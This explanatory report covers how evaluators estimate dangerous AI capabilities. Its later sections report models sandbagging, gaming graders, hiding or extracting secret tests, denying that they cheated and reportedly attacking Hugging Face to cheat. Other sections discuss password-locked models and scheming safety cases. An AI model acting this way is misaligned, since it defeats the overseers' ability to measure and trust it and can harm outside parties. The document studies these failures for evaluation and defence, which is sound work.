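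METR designed the procedure for a small, experienced team to complete in about a month. The weaknesses METR lists include the amount of labour and the risk of error. Evaluators can make the estimate too high by treating a real failure as spurious, or too low by treating a fixable failure as real.

An evaluator is especially likely to make the second error when a training stage has not yet been run. Forgetting the goal and losing track of earlier information are real failures, but reinforcement learning on long tasks is meant to correct them. The evaluator can allow for this by counting the real failures that the planned training targets. In the earlier example, Larch scored 45 out of 100 after the evaluator counted seven spurious failures as solved. If 20 of the other 55 failures came from losing track of a long task, the planned training could raise the score to as much as 65. To conclude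 that Larch would stay below a threshold of 50, the developer would need strong evidence that the training would fix only a few of those 20 failures.

### Do enhancements add up?

An adversary, or the developer's next training round, may combine several enhancements that the evaluator has measured only one at a time. The formula multiplies knowledge by skill. For a five-step task with k and r both at 0.5, raising k to 0.9 and r to 0.95 together adds about 11 times as much to the score as the sum of the gains from raising each alone.

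Qu tested models with worked examples of combining operations, with reinforcement learning, with both, and with neither. Every model scored zero when it had neither.

| Model and number of worked examples | Reinforcement learning only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 100 | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
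| Gemma-3-1B, 300 | 47.6% | 96.0% | 98.9% |

For the two Qwen models, the combined gain was far larger than the sum of the separate gains, because the examples gave reinforcement learning something to reward. For Gemma with 100 examples, the combined gain roughly equalled the sum. With 300 examples, the separate gains overlapped almost completely, since Gemma could solve nearly every problem with the examples alone. The combined gain from the same two enhancements can therefore be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum of their separate gains, depending on what the model lacks.

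The gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts often overlap, because both can turn an occasional success into a dependable one. In the larger chess models that Shen and colleagues trained, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt scores but hardly changed pass@16. Cheng and colleagues most often saw first-attempt scores rise while pass@1,024 fell. An evaluator who adds the two gains together would count some of the same successes twice.

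The overlap is smaller when the original model rarely succeeds. On one planning puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The order of training also matters. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions.

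Some additions make a model perform worse. METR tried two publicly available scaffolds with GPT-4, and both did noticeably worse than its own very simple one, so an evaluator can't assume that the most elaborate setup gives the highest score.

There is little direct evidence about how post-training enhancements combine on hazardous tasks. In a preliminary analysis for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel conclude that existing data aren't enough to forecast the gains from post-training enhancements well. They list how enhancements combine as a priority for experiments. The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated don't show this either. Multiplying a fivefold gain by a twentyfold one to get a hundredfold gain assumes that the two don't overlap.

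Evaluators can test combinations of the enhancements they already have. Testing every combination of five enhancements would take 32 versions of the test. A smaller design takes seven: it tests the model with none of them, with all five, and then with each one removed in turn. If removing an enhancement hardly lowers the score, probably either the others cover the same weakness or it never helped. To allow for a training stage that hasn't been run, the evaluator can include a short version of it as one of the five.

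## Can a failed test show that a capability is absent?

A model that completes a task without luck or cheating can do that task, but when a model fails, it may lack the capability or the test may be flawed. Barnett and Thiergart therefore conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. They think more thorough testing can't establish an upper bound as long as evaluators infer capability from behaviour.

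### Why a failure proves less than a success

Their main argument is that someone may later find a method that works. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model can turn a failure into a success, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. The system around the model can matter just as much. Riegler and colleagues found this when they removed the handmade scaffold from a very small model.

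A model can also pick up a skill from material in its prompt, such as examples or the results of earlier steps, without any change to its weights. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this in-context learning makes tests of separate skills hard to interpret. A model that narrowly fails on every component of a hazardous task may look safe, yet reach the necessary level once its prompt contains the right material.

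Evaluators may also miss a capability because they base their tests on the routes to harm they have thought of. A model learns from far more varied material than any person does. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no expert had considered.

Taken literally, the argument would apply even to the weakest language model of ten years ago, because nobody can rule out every method not yet invented. Evaluators therefore can't bound the absolute ceiling, but most decisions depend on what a particular actor could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this distinction. They say that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can elicit, and could in principle do so if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think current evaluations fall well short of this.

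A failed test is therefore some evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how often the test would have found the ability if it existed. Suppose evaluators think that Larch, the invented model, is as likely to have a hazardous ability as to lack it. If their elicitation would reveal the ability 60 per cent of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that Larch has it from 50 to 29 per cent. If the detection rate is 95 per cent, the probability falls to 5 per cent. Repeating the test reduces the chance of missing the ability through bad luck, but it doesn't help if the method could never reveal the ability.

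### Bounding what a particular actor could do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out what evaluators would have to show to turn a failed test into an upper bound. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to find a number that a model won't exceed in a particular deployment, such as how many hidden weaknesses the model could insert into a company's code each month. To find this number, evaluators replace each person or model they can't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

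The essay distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by what the stand-in replaces:

- In human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and tries to get dangerous performance from it by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning.
- In generalisation-bounding elicitation, a deliberately pessimistic version of the model stands in for the model itself, in case something in real use brings out dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't.

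The argument about human misuse has four premises. The evaluator must first specify the actor, because no team of testers could represent "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood Research uses lone terrorists as its example.

The testers must also be at least as able as that actor. For lone terrorists, the comparison has to include all those who might use the model, since only one of them needs to succeed. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber them, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training. They doubt that testers could match a hostile state, and public information about states' abilities is too limited to tell.

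The third premise is that the deployment keeps the same model, tools and surroundings as the test. A developer that adds a tool or a longer memory has created an untested system.

Finally, evaluators need to repeat the test as methods improve. Researchers publish many new scaffolds and fine-tuning techniques, so evaluators can use the same advances as attackers. Each failed test then supports the claim that the capability is out of reach for a limited period. If a later test shows that the model has the capability, the developer can restrict access or add safeguards.

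Dropping the claim that the bound is permanent is a good answer to the objection that someone may find a better method next year. The answer is less convincing when the actor can develop methods in secret. It also depends on the proxy tasks being no harder than the real ones, because failure on a harder task shows very little about whether the model can do the real one.

### What changes when the weights are public?

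For a model with published weights, the last two premises fail, and the first two become harder to support.

| Premise | Weights on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has named the actor | The company decides who gets access | The evaluator can still name a group, but can't keep anyone else out |
| The testers are at least as able | They can have access that attackers lack | Attackers have the same access, so testers need more skill, money or time |
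| The deployment stays fixed | The developer controls the model and its tools | Anyone can retrain the model or build new tools around it |
| Evaluators repeat the test and the developer can respond | The developer can restrict access | Evaluators can repeat the test, but nobody can recall the copies |

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss met the first premise and made a serious attempt at the second, since Wallace and colleagues described an adversary and trained the model as that adversary might. But the tests could not guarantee anything about versions that other people would make later. A developer that releases weights therefore has to set one safety margin that covers years of future improvement, while a developer that keeps its weights private only needs a margin that covers the months until its next test.

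Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models. If those experts were right, a company can rely on this argument against lone attackers but not against the states most able to exploit its model.

### Tests on abilities that researchers have hidden

In the example of Larch, the conclusion depended on how often elicitation reveals a real ability. Evaluators can't measure that rate on hazardous tasks, because they don't know which models have the ability. Some researchers have instead hidden an ability in a model and checked whether elicitation recovers it.

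Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password showed the true ability, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password. Their main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

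Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for long answers. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when the researchers had used a different password for each branch, although the results on MMLU varied by subject.

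The method fell short when the demonstrations were worse than the hidden ability. The models quickly got better at explaining mistakes in code but stopped well below their true level, probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden ability better than the demonstrations. When a weaker model, Llama-7B, supplied the demonstrations, the locked models outperformed it but often did far worse than they could with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, which had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

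Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes, but it did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, because the training then had too few correct answers to reward. The same shortage held back some of Qu's models.

A 2025 follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, added a second kind of model that resists elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true ability of both kinds, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more resistant models. An outside evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured these models correctly on the multiple-choice questions but missed their ability to write code. Combining techniques seemed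 to help.

Together, these experiments support fine-tuning as the strongest single method when an evaluator has good demonstrations. They don't give one detection rate for a calculation like the one for Larch, because the rate varied with the task, the quality of the demonstrations and how the researchers had hidden the ability.

### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

When fine-tuning raises a score, the model may already have had the ability or may have learned it during fine-tuning. The difference matters because an actor with a few examples and very little money can bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one usually takes much more data. Before fine-tuning, the two cases can look identical. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling them apart by how much the model has to learn from the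 training examples.

Training very few of a model's parameters can recover most of the performance gained from full fine-tuning. The 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares pretrained models with fully fine-tuned ones. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is one in 800,000.

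The measure that Donoway and colleagues use is called excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − n × L_final

Here L₁ is the model's loss on the first training example just before it learns from that example, L₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. L_final is its average loss on new examples after training. In bits, the loss is 2 for a pure guess between four options and close to 0 for a confident correct answer.

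Suppose Larch trains on 100 four-option questions. Its loss starts at 2 bits per question, which is equivalent to guessing, and ends at 0.5. If the loss drops to 0.5 after the first five questions and stays there, the EDL is 5 × 1.5, or 7.5 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 questions, the EDL is 75 bits. Larch starts and finishes at the same level in both cases, but in the second it needed ten times as much information from the training data.

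The EDL also grows differently in the two cases. Each extra example adds less than the one before when training brings out a latent ability, but the gain per example may rise at first when training teaches a new one, because the model has to encounter several separate ideas before it can handle the task in general. To check that prior knowledge causes the difference, the researchers first taught models a related skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation. The information needed to learn the main task then fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

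*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast across several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

An evaluator could use EDL to judge how easily someone else could repeat a successful elicitation. It is much less useful after a failed one. EDL depends on the training method, so a high value doesn't show that every other method would need as much data. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning, and Donoway and colleagues leave open whether it can predict the best performance a model could reach.

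### Abilities that a model has never assembled

In every password-locked model, the complete ability existed before the researchers hid it, so a demonstration only had to bring back a behaviour the model had already learned. A model may not yet have learned a composed capability. It may have the facts and some of the skills, but no training has taught it to put them together.

In Qu's experiments, two small Qwen models fine-tuned on 100 worked examples still rarely managed to combine operations that they could do separately, but adding reinforcement learning brought large gains. The models were therefore one ordinary stage of training away from the ability when they failed. An evaluator who had seen one example unlock a password-locked model might have taken the failure after 100 as strong evidence that the ability was far out of reach.

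Sorting abilities into latent and absent therefore leaves out an important case between the two. The multiplication experiment suggests that a model can be closer to or further from having an ability, since a related skill made the rest much easier to teach. For hazardous composed capabilities, the training most likely to supply what is missing is reinforcement learning on long tasks, which the EDL theory doesn't yet cover.

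There are other reasons to expect natural abilities to be harder to find than hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do well with the password, which probably made the hidden ability easier to recover. To test this, they also trained very small models that were locked from the beginning rather than afterwards. Those models could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data. Redwood Research points out a more basic limit, which is that researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to display, so these experiments can't show whether elicitation reaches anything beyond that level.

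The more resistant models in *The Elicitation Game* may be harder to elicit than most real ones, because nobody has tried to make a natural ability hard to find. For a skill that later training still has to assemble, though, the recovery rates from locked models are probably far too optimistic. If the true chance of revealing Larch's ability were 20 per cent instead of 95, a failed test would lower the probability that Larch has it from 50 per cent to only 44.

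### When the model may be holding back

A low score can also come from sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Similar behaviour can arise even if the model isn't acting strategically. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that it could result from a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or from training that removes open refusals but leaves the model giving poor answers. A dishonest developer could also train a model to mislead evaluators.

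There is evidence that models can underperform when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU and then told them to aim for lower ones. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions complied more readily. The experiment does not show that models tend to underperform unprompted.

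Redwood Research judged, when it wrote its essay, that models could not yet sandbag in a targeted way. Taylor and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, were more cautious by December 2025, citing evidence that leading models can recognise a test, behave differently during it and match the performance of a weaker system. They still thought that the models of the time would probably not escape basic monitoring.

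To find out whether evaluators could detect underperformance, Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. The other team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it was right about only one of the five, having missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it was right about two.

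The team was much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both models, although the team confirmed this for one of them only after the game. The same training sometimes raised a normal model's score by 10 percentage points, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. The size of the rise didn't measure the amount of underperformance either. On a set of hacking challenges, one demonstration raised the score of one of the two models by 36 points, while its password raised it by only 13.

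An evaluator estimating a ceiling can count the higher score whether the model had been holding back or had learned something useful. This distinction matters more when the evaluator has to decide whether to believe the model's scores on other tests.

Training the models to stop refusing raised none of their scores and lowered most. A helpful-only model can therefore still sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on examples of the task under test. For a hazardous task, someone has to write those examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can if the model might be better than any human expert. The encouraging results also come from two models built on the same Llama model and from tests with clear right answers. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might respond differently.

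Redwood Research suggests looking for unexpected results, such as a score far below the trend from earlier models, or failures on easy tasks by a model that succeeds on hard ones. These checks work best when scores rise predictably. A composed capability often stays near zero and then climbs steeply, so a very low score would also look normal in a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked these capabilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026)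 describes a review of this argument that took about four person-months.

The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them, the same comparison as in the Larch example. They gave no numbers because they thought any would be highly subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use, because DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and it was unclear what tools and accumulated context the model would have when DeepMind's staff used it.

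*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses parts of DeepMind's argument in a new safety case, but still lists added tools, scaffolding and memory as an unresolved doubt. It concludes that many of the doubts would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but are less serious in the new case because that case relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards.

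## When does an elicited score overstate the hazard?

An elicited score overstates the hazard when a model passes a test task by finding the answer online, exploiting a fault in the scoring, or doing only the easy part of the real job. Elicitation can make this more likely, because internet access, a command line and many attempts give the model more ways to pass without the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

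### Answers the model has seen or can look up

A model may have read a task's solution during training. METR advises evaluators to exclude such a task from the score only if they have specific evidence, since a high score could also mean that the model is good at the task. Evidence could include the model quoting an existing solution word for word, scoring highly while showing little understanding, or writing a working solution on the first try when the task normally takes repeated debugging.

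An agent with a browser can find the solution during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this mainly with an open research agent and six sets of medical questions, many of which people have copied onto revision sites and forums. They had a second language model read what the agent retrieved and flag any page that gave away the answer. When they compared these flags with human labels on one set, the second model had found 83 per cent of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

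On MedMCQA, an older question set, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 97 per cent of the main group of these correctly, compared with 84 per cent when its searches found benchmark-related sites but no leaked question or answer. If that difference held for every leaked answer, leaks would have added about 3 points to the total score. Wang and colleagues estimate that the largest effect, on a set of hard biology and chemistry questions, was up to 4 per cent. These comparisons assume that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest.

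Other audits have found much lower and much higher rates. Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and found that models had used online solutions to solve hacking challenges in at least 0.3 per cent of Cybench runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a June 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 by the software company Cursor. An auditor model judged that 63 per cent of successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known fix. The newer model and the public code repositories probably explain much of the difference, so an evaluator can't apply a standard discount to scores.

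Cutting off the internet would prevent most of this, but it would also remove a tool that real attackers have. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which coding tests run offline, while cyber tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. For a ceiling estimate, it matters whether the adversary could look up the same thing. Software documentation would help in a real attack, but the published answer to a practice challenge would not.

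### Enhancements fitted to the test

Evaluators who keep adjusting a scaffold or a fine-tuned model against the same tasks may end up with one that works only on them. METR suspects this when the score on the development set is much higher than on the test set, especially if the failures on the two sets look different. Evaluators can then try a less heavily tuned version. If it does better on the test set, the heavier tuning was making the test score too low.

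An elicited score is too high when evaluators choose enhancements by their results on the test set. Suppose Larch has a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of ten scaffolds it uses. The best of the ten would score about 47 or 48 on average through luck alone. Running the winning scaffold again on new tasks removes this bias.

### Successes that exploit the scoring

Models can also pass a test by satisfying its automatic scorer without doing the task, which Hamin and Edelman call grader gaming. In one of CAISI's cyber tests, the model had to break into a server through a particular flaw. In at least 4.8 per cent of runs, it passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead.

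Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80 per cent of runs, with or without an instruction not to cheat. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended, it cheated in 95 per cent.

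Evaluators therefore have to examine the run records. CAISI gives several language models the intended solution and has them review each record. It starts with reviewers that flag too much so that people can rule out the false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, reports that a language-model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, while extra hidden tests of the code added little. Every method can miss cases, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

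Cheating can also reveal a hazardous ability. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. An evaluator who recorded such runs only as failures would miss strong evidence of hacking skill. It makes more sense to exclude them from the task's score and separately report what the model did.

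### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on how such runs are scored. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, a metric that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it would complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually works much faster than the expert.

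METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which differs from the levels in METR's earlier protocol. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which P is 50 per cent), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting some cheating runs as successes raises the 16-hour figure to 65 per cent, the horizon rises to about 150 hours, because the flatter curve reaches 50 per cent only far beyond the longest task.

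METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
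| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, discarding those runs would also have removed many likely failures and made the estimated horizon too long. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours in any case.

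METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. This is reasonable for an ordinary new model, but the trend would be least helpful for one that had made an unexpected leap.

Repairing the faulty tasks and rerunning them would give better evidence than any of the three scoring rules. METR's guidelines allow this only if the task or agent has a clear bug, or if people now find the task much easier than the original human testers did. Without such a rule, a developer could dismiss inconvenient successes as flukes.

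### Tests that leave out the hard part

Even a legitimate success shows only that the model can do the test task. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

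METR thinks better elicitation could fix many of the problems, so the study doesn't show a fixed limit on ability. How much the score overstates the hazard also depends on the intended use. Some of the rejections were for untidy code, which wouldn't matter to an attacker, although code that didn't work would.

Automatic scoring may make overstatement more likely. Developers can train models on any task a program can grade, so models may do better on such tasks than on messier work, as METR (2026) warned in a January post about the limits of time horizons. The post also reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. A long time horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how long a project the model could manage in a laboratory.

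In biology, tests usually leave out the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents practical biology tasks, but notes that the agents can largely complete these by writing code. Its human experts also had to write code where they would normally use a design tool or work by hand, so the comparison may favor the models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes written questions meant to probe the know-how people gain from laboratory work. Such questions can test whether a model can name a remedy, but not whether a beginner could carry it out. The same limit applies to the written test on which fine-tuned gpt-oss outscored experts.

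An evaluator can look for this problem by listing the steps of the real task and marking which ones the proxy includes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also proposes rating both tasks on a set of features and calculating how similar they are. In an invented biosecurity example, the similarity is 0.78, which the method converts into an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid, but the two tasks differ by 0.4 or more on four of the 18 features. If one of those features were essential, the high average would hide the mismatch, so the evaluator also needs to compare results on the proxy with results on something closer to the real task.

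### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of this kind tested whether language models help beginners do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

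Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) using the internet alone. So few people finished that the result is compatible with the models either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and about 19 per cent without them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

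The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have had no effect. Their advantage was clearer in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with the models completed the step than of the group without them.

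Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their strong scores on written biology tests, but the models evidently did not give these users a large gain. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required precise analysis of genetic sequences, and beginners may have been unable to spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because video shows physical technique better than text does.

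An evaluator estimating the ceiling for a novice with a chatbot should therefore not treat a written score as the novice's chance of success in a laboratory. The trial doesn't justify a similar discount for trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about novices with better tools and more practice with AI. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and heavier use did not predict success on the one task where the researchers checked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

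The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Even the trial's low completion rates could therefore overstate what a novice would achieve alone in a real project.

### Which error costs more?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. An evaluator has to weigh the same two kinds of error, because a score may be too high or too low.

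Suppose that p is the probability that the hazardous capability is real, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real hazard. Adding a fully effective safeguard has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguard once p exceeds about 5 per cent. This supports leaning towards a high estimate for severe harms, but F, the loss from a false alarm, depends on the safeguard. The same evidence can therefore justify extra monitoring, which may have little downside, but not refusing all biology questions, which would greatly hinder researchers.

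A high estimate isn't always cautious. If a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an older one, an inflated score for the older model makes the new one look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore have to check the older model's successes as carefully as the new model's failures.

Reporting a range lets people use the appropriate figure for each decision. Larch's score of 57 is above the state agency's threshold of 50, but if five of its successes came from published answers and four from a scoring fault, its score without them would be 48. The evaluator can report a range of 48 to 57, explain the difference, then repair the nine tasks and run them again. If Larch solves at least two of them properly, it reaches the threshold.

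For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a range of 75 to 350 minutes with a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a confidence interval alone would have been misleading, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours counts every cheating run as a failure and so excludes both of the other estimates. A range from 11 to over 270 hours is too wide to settle much, but it shows where the uncertainty comes from. Repairing the tasks might close the gap between the estimates, but more runs of the same tasks would not.

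## What do developers and regulators require, and what do evaluators do?

Evaluators at the leading AI companies follow policies that the companies write themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. The main public text is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit that code and California's frontier AI law.

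The texts differ on which version of a model evaluators test, how hard they try to elicit its abilities, when they test again and how much margin they keep below a threshold.

| Text | Version tested | Elicitation | Repeat tests | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public models, and some internal ones | "Significant effort" | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No set margin |
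| Google, version 3.1 | New frontier models before external release, and later versions that have gained enough | "Appropriate" scaffolding and computation | Check for material gains after a post-training run | Alert threshold below each critical level |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Release candidate, in a form that rarely refuses | What the relevant adversary could extract | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Indicative threshold for each test |
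| EU code | The model before it goes on the market | At least what relevant misusers could manage | Updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models | Safety margin required, but no number |

### Why Anthropic dropped its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required evaluators to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. In an example from the current policy, a developer that triples both its computing power and its efficiency increases its effective compute ninefold. If that took a year, the developer would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months.

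Such a buffer suits an ability that improves steadily with scale. It is less suitable for a composed capability, because a change in post-training can improve performance as much as a large increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on some tests, certain enhancements had the same effect as a more than twentyfold increase in compute, so a single enhancement that the evaluators had missed could have used up the whole buffer.

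Anthropic removed both numbers in October 2024. It said new research could make specific methods outdated and the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Evaluators instead had to match the effort expected of adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

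The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of post-training improvements to six. As background, Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Its experience shows that testing more often leaves less time for post-training to add abilities between tests, but also gives evaluators less time to elicit the abilities a model already has.

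Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has neither the old numbers nor the 2024 standard of matching adversaries. For each threshold, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that neither ordinary use nor theft of the weights would make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument still depends on an estimate of the ceiling, but the policy lets the people who write the argument choose the estimation method.

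Crossing a threshold also has less automatic consequences than before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now treats the full set of protections as a recommendation to the whole industry. It commits to delaying its own work only in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors, though it may also pause at other times.

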